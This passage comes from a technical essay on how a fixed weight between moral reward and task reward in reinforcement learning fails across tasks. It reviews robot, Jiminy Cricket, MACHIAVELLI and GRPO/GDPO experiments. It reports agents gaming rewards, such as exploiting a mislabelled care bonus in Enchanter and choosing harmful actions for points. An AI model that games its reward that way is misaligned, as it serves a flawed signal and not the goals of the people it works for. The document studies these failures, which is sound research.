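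Both bounds become huge in large environments. The range of task return grows with the size of the rewards and the length of the episode, while the smallest moral gap shrinks as harm becomes rarer or comes later. If the agent can earn between 0 and 1 point a step over 1,000 steps, and the two closest policies' chances of harm differ by 1 in 10,000, the safe weight is 10 million. If the agent can choose any speed in a continuous range, like the speeding delivery car, there may be no finite bound.

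A weight of 10 million would also be useless. The bound makes the smallest moral difference outweigh the largest possible task gain, so an extra risk of one in 10,000 subtracts 1,000 points, which is all the agent could earn in the episode. The robot would stand still if moving were even that much riskier.

### A price or a rule

An agent may behave differently when task rewards grow, and whether this is a failure depends on what the weight is meant to represent. Researchers use the same weighted sum for two purposes. Vishwanath and colleagues found that many papers treat ethics as another reward to pursue alongside profit or efficiency, while others give no reward for ethical behaviour and sometimes penalise unethical behaviour, which is closer to a constraint.

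If the weight sets how many task points one unit of harm is worth, the agent ought to act differently when more is at stake. People accept that an ambulance may go through a red light where a delivery van has to wait. Similarly, a robot carrying blood to an operating theatre should have a larger task reward than one carrying stationery, and it may be right for it to push past two people. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty accordingly. A robot that would sacrifice any delivery, however urgent, to save a vase has its priorities wrong.

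A fixed order of priority can also do badly when circumstances change. The reason-based agent that Dargasz built always puts rescuing people above not pushing them off the bridge. She started it 1,000 times in a state where one person was in the water and another was in its way on the bridge, with a 50% chance that a collision would knock the second person in. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent made 761 rescues and pushed 456 people off the bridge. At 30%, it made only 413 rescues and still pushed 450 people. If the bridge clears in one step, as it did in her earlier version, waiting would have prevented the pushes but lost roughly 124 of those 413 rescues. Both harms are moral, but the same reasoning supports weighting moral reward against task reward instead of always ranking one first. Dargasz defends the ranking by saying that the moral judge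 who taught the agent did not know these probabilities, though she grants that people may reject it after seeing the results at 30%.

One argument for using the weight to enforce a rule is that some acts should be ruled out however large the task reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give the example of a robot sent to buy something, which should never decide to steal it. If the weight instead measured the harm of stealing, to be traded against task reward, a sufficiently expensive item would make stealing the right choice. Their break-even weight of 7 is also an implausible measure of harm, because it depends on the reward lost by arriving one step later and the reward for using a bin, not on how much it hurts to be hit by garbage. The 20 points at the destination don't measure how much good it does for the agent to arrive either, so raising them to 200 doesn't make hitting someone any more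 justified.

Predictability also matters, because people who share a corridor with a robot can't see its reward function. Dargasz asks for what she calls moral robustness, meaning that an agent's conduct should change in a morally significant way only in proportion to morally significant changes in its circumstances. But when a weighted agent changes its conduct depends on its reward design and how the environment works. Just moving a stationary person from one bridge to the other raised the weight Dargasz computed, though the bridges don't seem to differ morally.

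The dispute is about whether the task points measure something that could justify harm. They might for the robot carrying blood. But a change of units can't justify harm, so if that is all the designer has changed, the agent's new conduct is a failure on either view. The same is true of a change in the discount factor made to help training. On the price view, the designer should have converted the weight along with the units.

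Even where it makes sense to trade harm against task reward, tuning does not find the right weight, because the delivery robot behaves the same in its test building with a weight of 4 or 400. So a designer who picked 4 because it worked there can't later use that weight to justify pushing people for a more valuable parcel. Someone has to set the weight by judging the harm, as Mehta and Shah tried to do with happiness ratings.

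Most real jobs probably involve some harms that a robot is allowed to trade against its work and others that it isn't. A single weight w multiplies both kinds, so raising it enough to protect the baby also increases the penalty for damaging the vase. The designer can give each kind its own weight, but the weight that protects the baby still has to exceed the break-even value in every new environment.

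## What happened when one fixed weight was used on many tasks

A weight that works on one task should fail on another if the second task offers more task gain per unit of harm. Several research teams have tested this, usually as a comparison for their own method. They trained agents on a handful of tasks with the same fixed penalty and recorded the reward the agents earned and the cost or harm they caused. The earliest of these results come from simulated robots, where the penalty is for a physical cost such as motor effort, not for harm to anyone.

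The weight works the same way mathematically in both cases, because the agent only receives numbers. But a robot cannot move without using its motors, so a heavy penalty on effort favours standing still. A delivery robot can usually deliver its parcels without pushing anyone. The simulator also measures effort exactly, while wrongdoing is harder to measure, and in most of the moral experiments below a trained classifier estimates which actions are wrong.

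### Simulated robots

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it whenever it was outside a safe zone narrower than the circle. There were no walls, so only the penalty gave the robot a reason to stay inside. With a penalty factor of 1, the robot ran for reward and spent a great deal of time outside the zone. With a factor of 5, it stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

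The only other value tried was 50, so a factor of 2 or 3 might have worked. It's also possible that no value works, because a policy that earns a fair reward at a moderate cost can lie off the convex hull, as the delivery robot's 14-second route does. Either way, a factor tuned on a slightly different robot would probably not work on this one.

The failure at 5 may partly come from the order in which the robot learns. Before it can run, it earns almost no reward, so the penalty dominates what it learns. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of large fixed penalties, because the agent settles early on behaviour that keeps the cost down and never learns to earn the reward. Achiam and colleagues saw the opposite problem when they let the penalty adjust itself during training. It seemed high enough until the robot learned to run, about 350 rounds in, and then the costs rose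 sharply. The weight a robot needs can therefore change within a single task, as the robot learns how much reward it can earn.

In 2018, Tessler and colleagues compared fixed penalties on six simulated robots. To spare the motors, they set a limit of 25% on average torque, the turning force the motors apply. Each cell below gives a robot's torque, then its task reward. The last column shows their own method, which raises or lowers the penalty during training.

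| Robot | No penalty | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 100 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 28.4%, 3,199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 31.4%, 1,768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
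| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 35.9%, 1,234 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

At a penalty of 0.1, Swimmer and Humanoid exceeded the limit. The other four tasks met it but lost very different shares of the reward they had earned without a penalty: 23% for Ant, 67% for Hopper, 76% for Walker2d and 100% for HalfCheetah. Walker2d had already been under the limit without a penalty, so it didn't need to lose any reward to meet it.

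Tessler and colleagues suggest that robots with a higher task return need a larger penalty, and they contrast Ant with Swimmer. Their example only partly supports this. Swimmer earns far less than Ant and lost a larger share of its reward at 0.1, but it was also the one that broke the limit. The size of the task return does not predict the weight on its own, because the ratio in the break-even formula depends on how much reward an extra unit of torque brings, which differs from body to body.

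Some of the odd results can't be due to the weight. If training always found the best policy, a higher penalty could never raise the total cost, yet Swimmer used more torque with a tiny penalty than with none. Humanoid was over the limit at every fixed penalty and used the most torque at 100, possibly because the penalty adds up over an episode while the limit applies to the average step. If a fall ends the episode, a humanoid that falls right away collects little penalty, however hard its motors were working.

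The adaptive method slightly exceeded the torque limit on Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. On a strict count, it stayed within the limit on three robots, while a fixed penalty of 100 did so on five. Its advantage was in reward. HalfCheetah earned 1,547 at 26.7% torque with the adaptive method, but nothing with a fixed penalty of 0.1 or 100. For a motor, 26.7% is close enough to the 25% limit, but the same overshoot would be harder to accept if the limit were on injuries.

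Tessler and colleagues left wide gaps between their fixed values, testing none between 0.00001 and 0.1. Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, filled these gaps by testing eight penalties in tenfold steps from 0.00001 to 100. They used the same robots except Humanoid, with a torque limit of 0.4, and concluded that no value was good for all five robots. Penalties of 0.1 and below tended to give high reward and more violations, while penalties of 1 and above tended to give low reward and fewer violations. They picked 0.001 as the best fixed value for their later comparisons.

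This study is weaker evidence against fixed weights than it looks. Hu and colleagues combined ordinary reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and produces new ones from the best. In the fixed-penalty runs, the evolutionary half selected policies by task reward alone and supplied much of the experience that the other half learned from. On HalfCheetah with a large penalty, violations fell at first and then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 training steps, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the conflict between the two halves. None of the methods they compared, including the adaptive ones, met the limit on HalfCheetah or Walker2d.

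A penalty weight of 0.1 was enough to stop HalfCheetah from moving in 2018, but in 2023 it was among the values that tended to keep reward high while the robot broke the limit. This is only a hint that a weight may not transfer even between two ways of training the same robot, because the two teams used different learning algorithms and may have scaled torque differently.

These experiments are three to nine years old, and the policies were small neural networks with two hidden layers. Better training would probably remove the stranger entries in the table, but not the dependence on task reward, which holds even for a perfectly trained agent.

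### One penalty in the Jiminy Cricket games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested a penalty for wrongdoing on Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures from the 1980s game company Infocom. The player reads a scene description, types a command and earns points for solving puzzles. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking where the player does something good or bad, with a severity from 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1.

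The games often reward immoral actions. Human experts wrote walkthroughs that reach the full score with few unnecessary immoral actions, yet 17.2% of the actions that earned points in them were immoral.

The agent does not see the students' labels, which serve only to score its conduct. Its artificial conscience is a language model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on short moral judgements, and that gives every possible command an immorality score. Lubbers (2023), in *Natural Language Processing and Reinforcement Learning to Generate Morally Aligned Text*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, sets out the rule:

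adjusted value = Q − w if the immorality score is above a cutoff, and Q otherwise

Q is the agent's estimate of the return that follows from a command. The technique is called policy shaping because it affects the choice of command and leaves the game's reward unchanged. The designer must set two numbers, the weight w and the cutoff. Every command over the cutoff gets the same penalty, even if one is a petty theft and another is a murder.

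Like a weight on rewards, w has to exceed what the agent gains by misbehaving. Here, that gain is the difference in Q between the best forbidden command and the best permitted one in each scene. But because the penalty is subtracted from Q when the agent chooses a command, a long delay between the act and the harm doesn't shrink it.

Hendrycks and colleagues set w at 10. Averaged over the games, the agent with the conscience behaved less immorally throughout training than the agent without one and got about as far. This apparent success may have depended on the agents being poor players. According to Lubbers, they completed an average of 3.64% of a game, with or without the conscience. In a game worth 100 points that is less than 4 points, so a penalty of 10 outweighs nearly everything such an agent has learned to gain. An agent able to finish the game would gain much more from some of the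 game's thefts and murders, and a weight of 10 might no longer be enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to expose the agents to more of each game by starting them at five points along the expert walkthrough, from the beginning to 80% of the way through. In a trial with the agent without a conscience, this raised the number of different labelled events it met by 240%. Starting later gives an agent access to later chances to gain reward by acting immorally, but it does not give the agent the skill to exploit them, and that skill makes a larger weight necessary.

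Lubbers tried much larger weights on one of the games, the murder mystery *Suspect*. He and his fellow students labelled its events by hand on five moral dimensions, each from −3 to 3. He used a weight of 100,000 as a stand-in for infinity. Two of his agents put moral acts first, and two put immoral acts first. In each pair, one agent pursued game points when no moral choice was available and the other ignored points. Only the agent that put moral acts first and also pursued points made any progress. The others mostly got stuck in loops. Lubbers attributes this to the open-ended commands, which let a player repeat an immoral act, such as hitting himself, in almost any scene.

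An agent that ignored morality completed about 7% of *Suspect*, and one with a weight of 10 reached 3% at best. These figures are rough because they come from so few runs of a single game, but the loops do point to a difference between penalties and bonuses. An agent can avoid a penalty by choosing another action, but a large bonus for a repeatable act gives it a reason to repeat only that act.

### MACHIAVELLI and shaping at test time

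MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, is larger, with 134 text games and more than 572,000 scenes. The player chooses from a list of actions instead of typing commands. Labels record 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as killing and deception, along with power-seeking and disutility (lowering other characters' well-being).

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used it to compare a fixed penalty applied during training with a method that needs no retraining. They chose ten of the 30 test games for their coverage of the labels and trained a separate agent on each. In the table below, points are a percentage of those available. The other columns are scaled so that an agent picking actions at random scores 100, and lower scores are better.

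| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained with a fixed penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Shaped at test time, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| Shaped at test time, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 96 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 89 | 66 |

The second row shows the trade-off. The agent that scored the most points also committed 62% more violations than random play. The fixed-penalty agent comes from Pan and colleagues and works much like the one in Jiminy Cricket, but it has separate weights for immorality, disutility and power-seeking.

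Mujtaba and colleagues trained this agent with one group of settings for all ten games. It lost 2 of its 29.7 points and removed about nine tenths of the extra violations. This is the best result among the fixed penalties in this section, and it conflicts with the robot experiments. The games share a format, and the list of actions probably often includes a harmless one that barely lowers the player's score. If so, the ratios in the break-even formula would be low, and the same weight would work for many games. But the figures are averages, and a setting that was too weak in one game and too strict in another could produce the same ones, so they don't show that the settings worked well in every game.

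The test-time method leaves training alone. An agent first learns a game for points only. When it plays, classifiers read the scene and each available action and estimate how likely the action is to involve, say, killing. The method turns these estimates into a second set of probabilities that favours harmless actions, and then mixes the two:

chance of an action = (1 − α) · P_game + α · P_moral

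P_game is the probability from the trained agent, and P_moral is the probability from the classifiers. At α = 0 the agent plays only for points, and at α = 1 the classifiers alone determine its actions.

Mujtaba and colleagues varied α between 0.2 and 0.8 for five kinds of violation. As α rose, violations generally fell, and so did the score. The unshaped agent scored 29.7, but no setting in that range scored much above 20. When they applied the method on top of the fixed-penalty agent, an α of 0.6 worked best for trespassing and stealing, while other kinds of violation needed a higher value. They say the right α may differ between applications and needs further study.

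Because α mixes probabilities, larger task rewards can't override the classifiers. If a scene has two options, and the trained agent would kill with probability 0.99 while the classifiers assign killing a probability of 0.05, then at α = 0.8 the agent kills with probability 0.24. If the game's rewards grow tenfold and the trained agent's probability rises from 0.99 to practically 1, the result is still 0.24. In this respect α transfers better than a weight on rewards.

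However, a fixed weight can't rule any action out. In a game with 20 such scenes, an agent at α = 0.8 has less than a 1% chance of getting through without killing anyone. A longer episode makes a violation more likely even if every scene stays the same. The number of moral concerns also matters, because the method averages the classifiers equally. With ten classifiers at α = 0.5, each accounts for only 5% of the decision.

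The mixing probably also explains why the scores drop so far. When every option in a scene is harmless, the classifiers provide no useful information, but they still determine the action with probability α. At α = 0.5, the agent would then act more or less at random in half of the harmless scenes. A penalty with a cutoff doesn't affect those scenes unless the classifier wrongly flags an option as harmful.

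Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method beats the fixed-penalty agent on ethical behaviour. At α = 0.5, it reduces total violations only from 106 to 100, which is too little to justify losing nearly half of the points. The method does much better when the designer cares about one particular wrong. At α = 1, an agent steered away from killing scored 50 on killing, compared with 102 for the fixed-penalty agent.

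Reducing one kind of wrongdoing can increase another. Across the steered agents, killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, but deception and spying tended to move in the opposite direction, likely because lying is often the alternative to murder in these games. Most people would accept more lying in exchange for less killing, but a designer who applied the weight only to deception could get an agent that lies less and kills more.

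### Wrong weight or wrong classifier

An agent with an artificial conscience can misbehave because the weight is too low or because the classifier did not recognise an action as wrong. Raising the weight helps only in the first case, because an action the classifier misses carries no penalty at any weight. False alarms make an agent avoid harmless actions and score badly, which looks like the effect of too high a weight. A designer who responds by lowering the weight also weakens the protection against real harm.

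The MACHIAVELLI results allow a rough separation of the weight's effect from the classifier's. At α = 1 the points do not affect the agent's choices, so the weight cannot be too low. Most of the remaining gap between this agent and the one that uses the true labels should come from the classifier, though some may come from randomness in how the agents pick actions. Each shaped agent in the table is steered against the type of wrongdoing in its row. The last column is the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct, calculated from the recall and F1 scores in the extended version of the paper, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025).

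| Wrong | Points only | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | True labels | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 162 | 101 | 50 | 30 | 11% |
| Physical harm | 180 | 85 | 62 | 43 | 45% |
| Deception | 142 | 79 | 65 | 34 | 29% |
| Unfairness | 172 | 100 | 90 | 23 | 1% |

For killing, the weight was a larger problem than the classifier's errors. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 halved the score, and perfect labels would have removed another 20 points. The classifier's errors mattered more for unfairness, where raising α to 1 lowered the score by only 10 points and the errors account for most of the remaining 67. The unfairness classifier missed a third of the unfair actions, and nearly all of the actions it flagged were not unfair.

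The classifiers' average accuracy of 88.8% is a poor guide to how many of their alarms are false. Killing occurs in roughly 100 of the 20,000 labelled choices, so a classifier can be right about 92% of them and still raise eight false alarms for every correct one. Mujtaba and colleagues accept these false alarms in order to catch most violations, arguing that they only make the agent more cautious. That is reasonable in a game, where caution only loses points, but a rescue robot that avoids harmless actions could leave someone in the water.

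Sagar (2026), in *Patronus*, a master's thesis at Delft, offers a second comparison. Sagar went back to Jiminy Cricket and replaced the single immorality score with five dimensions from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people's moral judgements rest on: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A language model labelled the games' moral events in advance, marking for each dimension whether the player had shown the virtue, the opposing vice or neither. The agent's rule became:

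adjusted value = Q − 10 × Σ share × (vice − virtue)

The sum runs over the five dimensions, and the shares add up to 1. Sagar kept the factor of 10 for consistency with Hendrycks and colleagues, but with equal shares of 0.2, a typical wrong, such as an act that only causes harm, now loses 2 points instead of 10.

Over five games, Sagar's agent, with its smaller penalty, committed 0.03 vices for each percent of the game it completed, compared with 0.10 for the agent with the original conscience and 0.09 for an agent with none. It also completed 6.3% of the games on average, against 5.0% for the agent with the original conscience. So too low a weight is probably not why the original conscience failed here. More likely, it misjudged the commands.

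However, the comparison favours Sagar's agent because Sagar used the same labels to guide it and to score it, so any wrong the labels missed affected neither its training nor its results. Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored against the students' labels on all 25 games, found that their artificial conscience reduced immoral behaviour. Sagar also checked 150 of the language model's labels by hand, agreed completely with 70.7% of them and found 19.3% entirely wrong. The model labelled everything three times with very similar results, so its mistakes were consistent and a majority vote could not remove them.

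Sagar then varied the shares to imitate the moral priorities of American liberals, moderates and conservatives, as measured in an earlier survey. The liberal profile gives care 26% of the weight and the conservative one 20%. Total harm rose as the share for care fell, from 0.79 for the liberal agent to 0.83 for the moderate one and 0.88 for the conservative one. But the moderate agent cheated least, even though its share for fairness lies between the other two. Sagar suspects this was chance, because both of the other agents ran into one stretch of heavy cheating. Loyalty and betrayal made up only 18 of the 767 labels, so these games hardly test the weight on loyalty, and a designer who chose it badly might discover the mistake only in a game with more betrayals.

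In the game *Enchanter*, a labelling error rewarded agents for trying to walk into danger. A player who tries to enter a dangerous area gets a warning and has to stay put. The language model labelled this event as care, so the agent received a bonus for each attempt. The agents exploited this, the moderate one most of all, and nearly all of the care that Sagar's agents showed came from this game. A higher moral weight would have made the problem worse, because the bonus is proportional to the weight.

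## Rescaling rewards so that one weight can be reused

A designer can stop the break-even weight from growing with the task rewards by putting both rewards on a common scale before weighting them. If the designer divides the task return and the moral return each by its own typical size, a tenfold increase in task rewards cancels out and the same weight keeps working. The calculations below are original unless a source is named.

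### Clipping

The simplest way to rescale rewards is to clip them, which means cutting off every reward at fixed limits, such as −1 and 1. DeepMind did this with its Atari-playing agents of 2015 so that the same training settings would work for games with very different scores. For the delivery robot, clipping makes a parcel worth 1 point whether the owner had set it at 20 or 500.

Clipping the task reward also changes the task. The robot still loses 1 point each second, so no delivery is worth the trip and it stays on its charger. Clipping the moral reward is worse, because breaking someone's leg (−10) then counts the same as pushing them (−1).

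Clipping also limits the reward at each step, but not the total return. The warehouse robot that disables a safety gate gains only 1 extra point per step, so clipping does not lower the weight needed to deter it.

### Dividing by the spread of returns

A better measure of size is the standard deviation of the returns, which is how widely they spread around their average. PopArt (van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) keeps a running average and spread of the returns that a neural network is learning to predict, and trains the network on the rescaled values. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same in the original units. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) says that such methods aim to make an agent treat all its tasks as equally important.

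To apply the idea to moral reward, a designer can keep a separate spread for each reward, σ_T for task return and σ_M for moral return:

total = task return / σ_T + w · moral return / σ_M

Rescaling multiplies the break-even weight by σ_M / σ_T. If the agent in the civility game tries its three policies equally often, σ_T is 1.76, σ_M is 0.32 and the break-even weight falls from 7 to 1.29. If all task rewards then grow tenfold, σ_T does too, so the break-even weight stays at 1.29 and a designer who had settled on a weight of 1.4 could keep it.

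The rescaled weight can still work when a new shortcut is added. The shortcut with a task return of 10 and a moral return of −0.5 raised the original break-even weight from 7 to 12.7. If the agent tries all four policies equally often, the shortcut also widens the spread of task returns, and the rescaled break-even weight falls slightly, to 1.18. But if the shortcut makes up only 1% of the agent's attempts, the spread hardly changes and the rescaled break-even weight is 2.2. An agent with a weight of 1.4 then starts taking the shortcut. As it does so more often, the spread of task returns grows and the moral reward gains influence, which can lead the agent back to the bin. Whether 1.4 is enough therefore depends on the agent's recent behaviour.

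Rescaling also removes differences that ought to matter. If a robot has only two routes, the rescaled break-even weight is always 1, because each reward's spread is proportional to its gap between the routes. At a weight of 1.1, the robot won't push people whether it is carrying stationery or blood for an operation, and at 0.9 it will push them even if they would break a hip rather than stumble. The weight transfers between these cases only because rescaling has removed the size of the gain and of the harm.

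### Normalising the sum or its parts

Language-model training often normalises advantages instead of returns. An advantage is how much better an attempt did than average. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and then normalise the total. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) and *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) both argue for normalising each reward before adding them.

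The difference is easy to see in a group of four attempts at a job worth 100 task points, with a moral reward of −1 for harming someone and a weight of 1:

| Attempt | Task reward | Moral reward | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and harms someone | 100 | −1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Succeeds harmlessly | 100 | 0 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Fails and harms someone | 0 | −1 | −1.01 | −2 |
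| Fails harmlessly | 0 | 0 | −0.99 | 0 |

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If the designer adds the two rewards before normalising, training encourages a harmful success almost as much as a harmless one. Normalising the total divides both rewards by the same number, so their ratio stays at 100 to 1 and the weight is no easier to reuse. If the designer normalises each reward before adding them, the harm cancels out the success, so training doesn't encourage the harmful attempt.

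Girgis and colleagues give the general rule. Adding first has the same effect as giving each normalised reward a weight of

w × (spread of that reward) / (spread of the total)

In the table, this is 1 for the task reward and 0.01 for the moral reward. The effective weight also changes from group to group because both spreads change.

The distortion can go in either direction. Girgis and colleagues tested an agent that had to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid without stepping on lava. When they added the rewards before normalising, a lava weight of just 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum. This is probably because only the lava penalty varies in a group where every run reaches the goal, so dividing by the spread brings even a tiny penalty up to full strength. When they normalised the rewards before adding them, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached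 the goal more often. They count this as better control, but a designer who wants lava off limits might prefer the first result if it didn't depend on what else varied within the group.

Their driving experiment is closer to a real application. They trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path. They compared weighting four objectives equally, at 0.25 each, with giving a weight of 0.8 to staying in the drivable area. The table shows the share of real test scenes in which the car stayed in that area.

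| Training | Equal weights | 0.8 on drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Added, then normalised | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Normalised, then added | 66.1% | 76.5% |

More than tripling the weight barely helped when the rewards were added before normalising, but helped a good deal when they were normalised before adding. However, the model had stayed within the drivable area in 78.9% of scenes before this training, and all four combinations of weight and order lowered that share. Normalising first gave changes to the weight a larger effect, but did not determine which weight to use. When the weights were instead adjusted automatically during training to meet set limits, the share rose to 88.7% with adding first and 92.8% with normalising first.

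Girgis and colleagues left traffic lights out of the weighted objectives because the model almost always obeyed them. In the harder, synthetic test scenes, it ran a light 1.9% of the time before training. With equal weights, that rose to 3.2% when they added the rewards before normalising and 2.9% when they normalised before adding. The increase is small, but it suggests that good behaviour before training is a poor reason to leave a moral term out.

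### When the easier reward wins

Liu and colleagues call their method Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. In their example, two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and the second answer fails both. GRPO gives the answers advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 whether the first passes one test or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the advantages are 1.41 and −1.41 when the first answer passes both. It then normalises the sums over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the size of the updates steady however many rewards there are.

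GDPO did moderately better than GRPO in the reported experiments. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on two rewards, one for calling software tools correctly and one for the format of the answer. It averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and got the format right 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the division by the spread from GRPO also makes more combinations of rewards distinguishable, but the model trained this way got the format right in 0% of its answers.

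Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing a weight has the effect a designer would expect. A 7-billion-parameter model earned one reward for solving maths problems and another for keeping its answer under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). To make the model put correctness first, they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On problems from a hard competition, the share of overlong answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm. It clearly rose only when the weight was 0.25. Although normalising puts the two rewards on the same scale, they explain that a short answer is still much easier to produce than a correct one, so the model learns to be short whatever the weights.

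Girgis and colleagues found a similar problem when they used GDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on primary-school maths. Its answers shrank to 127 tokens on average, and 77% were right. With their own method, which adjusts the reward weights during training, answers averaged 257 tokens and 89% were right.

Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight now made long answers steadily more common, as intended. The equivalent for moral reward would be to reward the delivery robot for a parcel only if it pushed nobody on the way. The crowded corridor would then be worth −10 and the empty one 4, and a more valuable parcel would only widen the gap.

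### Rare violations

Unlike a length reward, a moral reward is almost always zero for a reasonably well-behaved agent. If one attempt in a group of 16 does harm, its moral advantage after normalising is −3.87, but if eight do harm, each gets −1. Normalising cancels out the severity of the harm, so only its rarity within the group matters. This may partly explain why halving the length weight changed so little, because once overlong answers are rare, each one gets a large penalty even at a weight of 0.5.

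Some of this magnification is useful, because rare harm needs a larger weight anyway. If harm becomes a hundred times rarer, the break-even weight rises a hundredfold without rescaling, but only about tenfold if the designer divides moral return by its spread.

Normalising also magnifies errors. If a classifier gives 15 harmless answers an immorality score of 0.01 and another harmless answer 0.02, the last one gets a moral advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had described how to poison someone and scored 0.99. Classifiers for rare wrongs already raise many false alarms, and normalising turns tiny differences in their scores into full-strength penalties. Designers usually add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, but this suppresses the noise only if the constant is larger than the noise, and then it also weakens small but real signals.

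If all 16 attempts do the same harm, the moral reward does not vary, so it contributes nothing to the update. The agent learns from that group only through the task reward, just as it would if all 16 had been harmless.

### Limiting each reward's influence

Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace the weight with a limit on how far each reward may change the policy in one round of training. Each round has three steps:

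1. For each reward, estimate Q, the return that follows from each action.
2. For each reward separately, work out an improved set of action probabilities, in which the new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability × exp(Q / η).
3. Train a single policy to match all of these sets as closely as possible.

The designer sets a number ε for each reward. The algorithm chooses the temperature η so that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old action probabilities is no more than ε. A reward with a larger ε has more influence. If two equally likely actions have Q values of 6 and 0 and η is 6, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely as the second. If the reward grows twentyfold, the same ε gives an η of 120, and the odds are still 2.7 to 1.

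They first tested this on a single choice between three actions: one best for the first reward, one best for the second, and a compromise. With suitable settings, both their method and a weighted sum led the agent to choose the compromise when the designer valued the rewards equally, and the preferred reward's best action when the designer favoured one. Then they multiplied the first reward by 20. The weighted agent switched to the first reward's best action, even when the weights were 0.1 for the first reward and 0.9 for the second, while the new method's policies did not change.

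In a harder test, a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues multiplied the energy penalty by ten, agents trained with their method still ran well, but none of the weighted agents did, across a wide range of weights.

Both tests change only the units of a reward, and they are good evidence that a tuned ε still works after such a change. Neither adds a new temptation or makes the harm more serious, so they don't show whether a tuned ε would keep an agent honest in a richer environment. The designer must still choose the ratio between the two values of ε. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say that when the rewards in a task compete, a very strong preference for saving energy or avoiding collisions produces a robot that does nothing.

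The method preserves some differences in stakes. Each reward has one temperature for all states, so within an environment, the moral reward changes the policy more when the options differ greatly in moral value than when they differ only slightly. But the method removes differences between environments. The same ε gives the moral reward as much influence over a robot that might injure patients as over one that might scuff a wall. GRPO and GDPO normalise within each prompt, so they also remove differences between prompts. A prompt about a minor discourtesy can produce the same moral advantages as one about a murder.

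### Proportional say

Philosophers face a version of the scale problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give an agent several theories, each with its own reward and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. Moral theories have no common unit, so the natural approach of multiplying each theory's reward by its credence and adding the results favours whichever theory uses larger numbers.

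The test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person. Under a utilitarian theory, where all harm counts, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under a deontological theory, where here only harm the agent causes counts, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. If the agent gives the two theories equal credence, it diverts the trolley when X is more than 2. If someone writes the deontological penalty for diverting as −10 instead of −1, the agent diverts only when X is more than 11, even though the theory's ranking of the two actions is unchanged.

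Ecoffet and Lehman propose that each theory should have "proportional say", meaning influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its rewards. Variance voting is one way to achieve this. For each theory, the agent calculates the variance of the expected returns across the available actions, averages it over the states it encounters, and divides the returns by the square root of that average. With X spread evenly between 1 and 10 and equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley when X is more than about 6, and rewriting −1 as −10 makes no difference.

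That threshold depends on the other emergencies the agent encounters. If X instead ranges from 1 to 100, the utilitarian returns vary more, and each life counts for less after normalising. The same agent now diverts the trolley only if X is more than about 58, so it lets fifty people die, although it would have acted to save seven in the first world.

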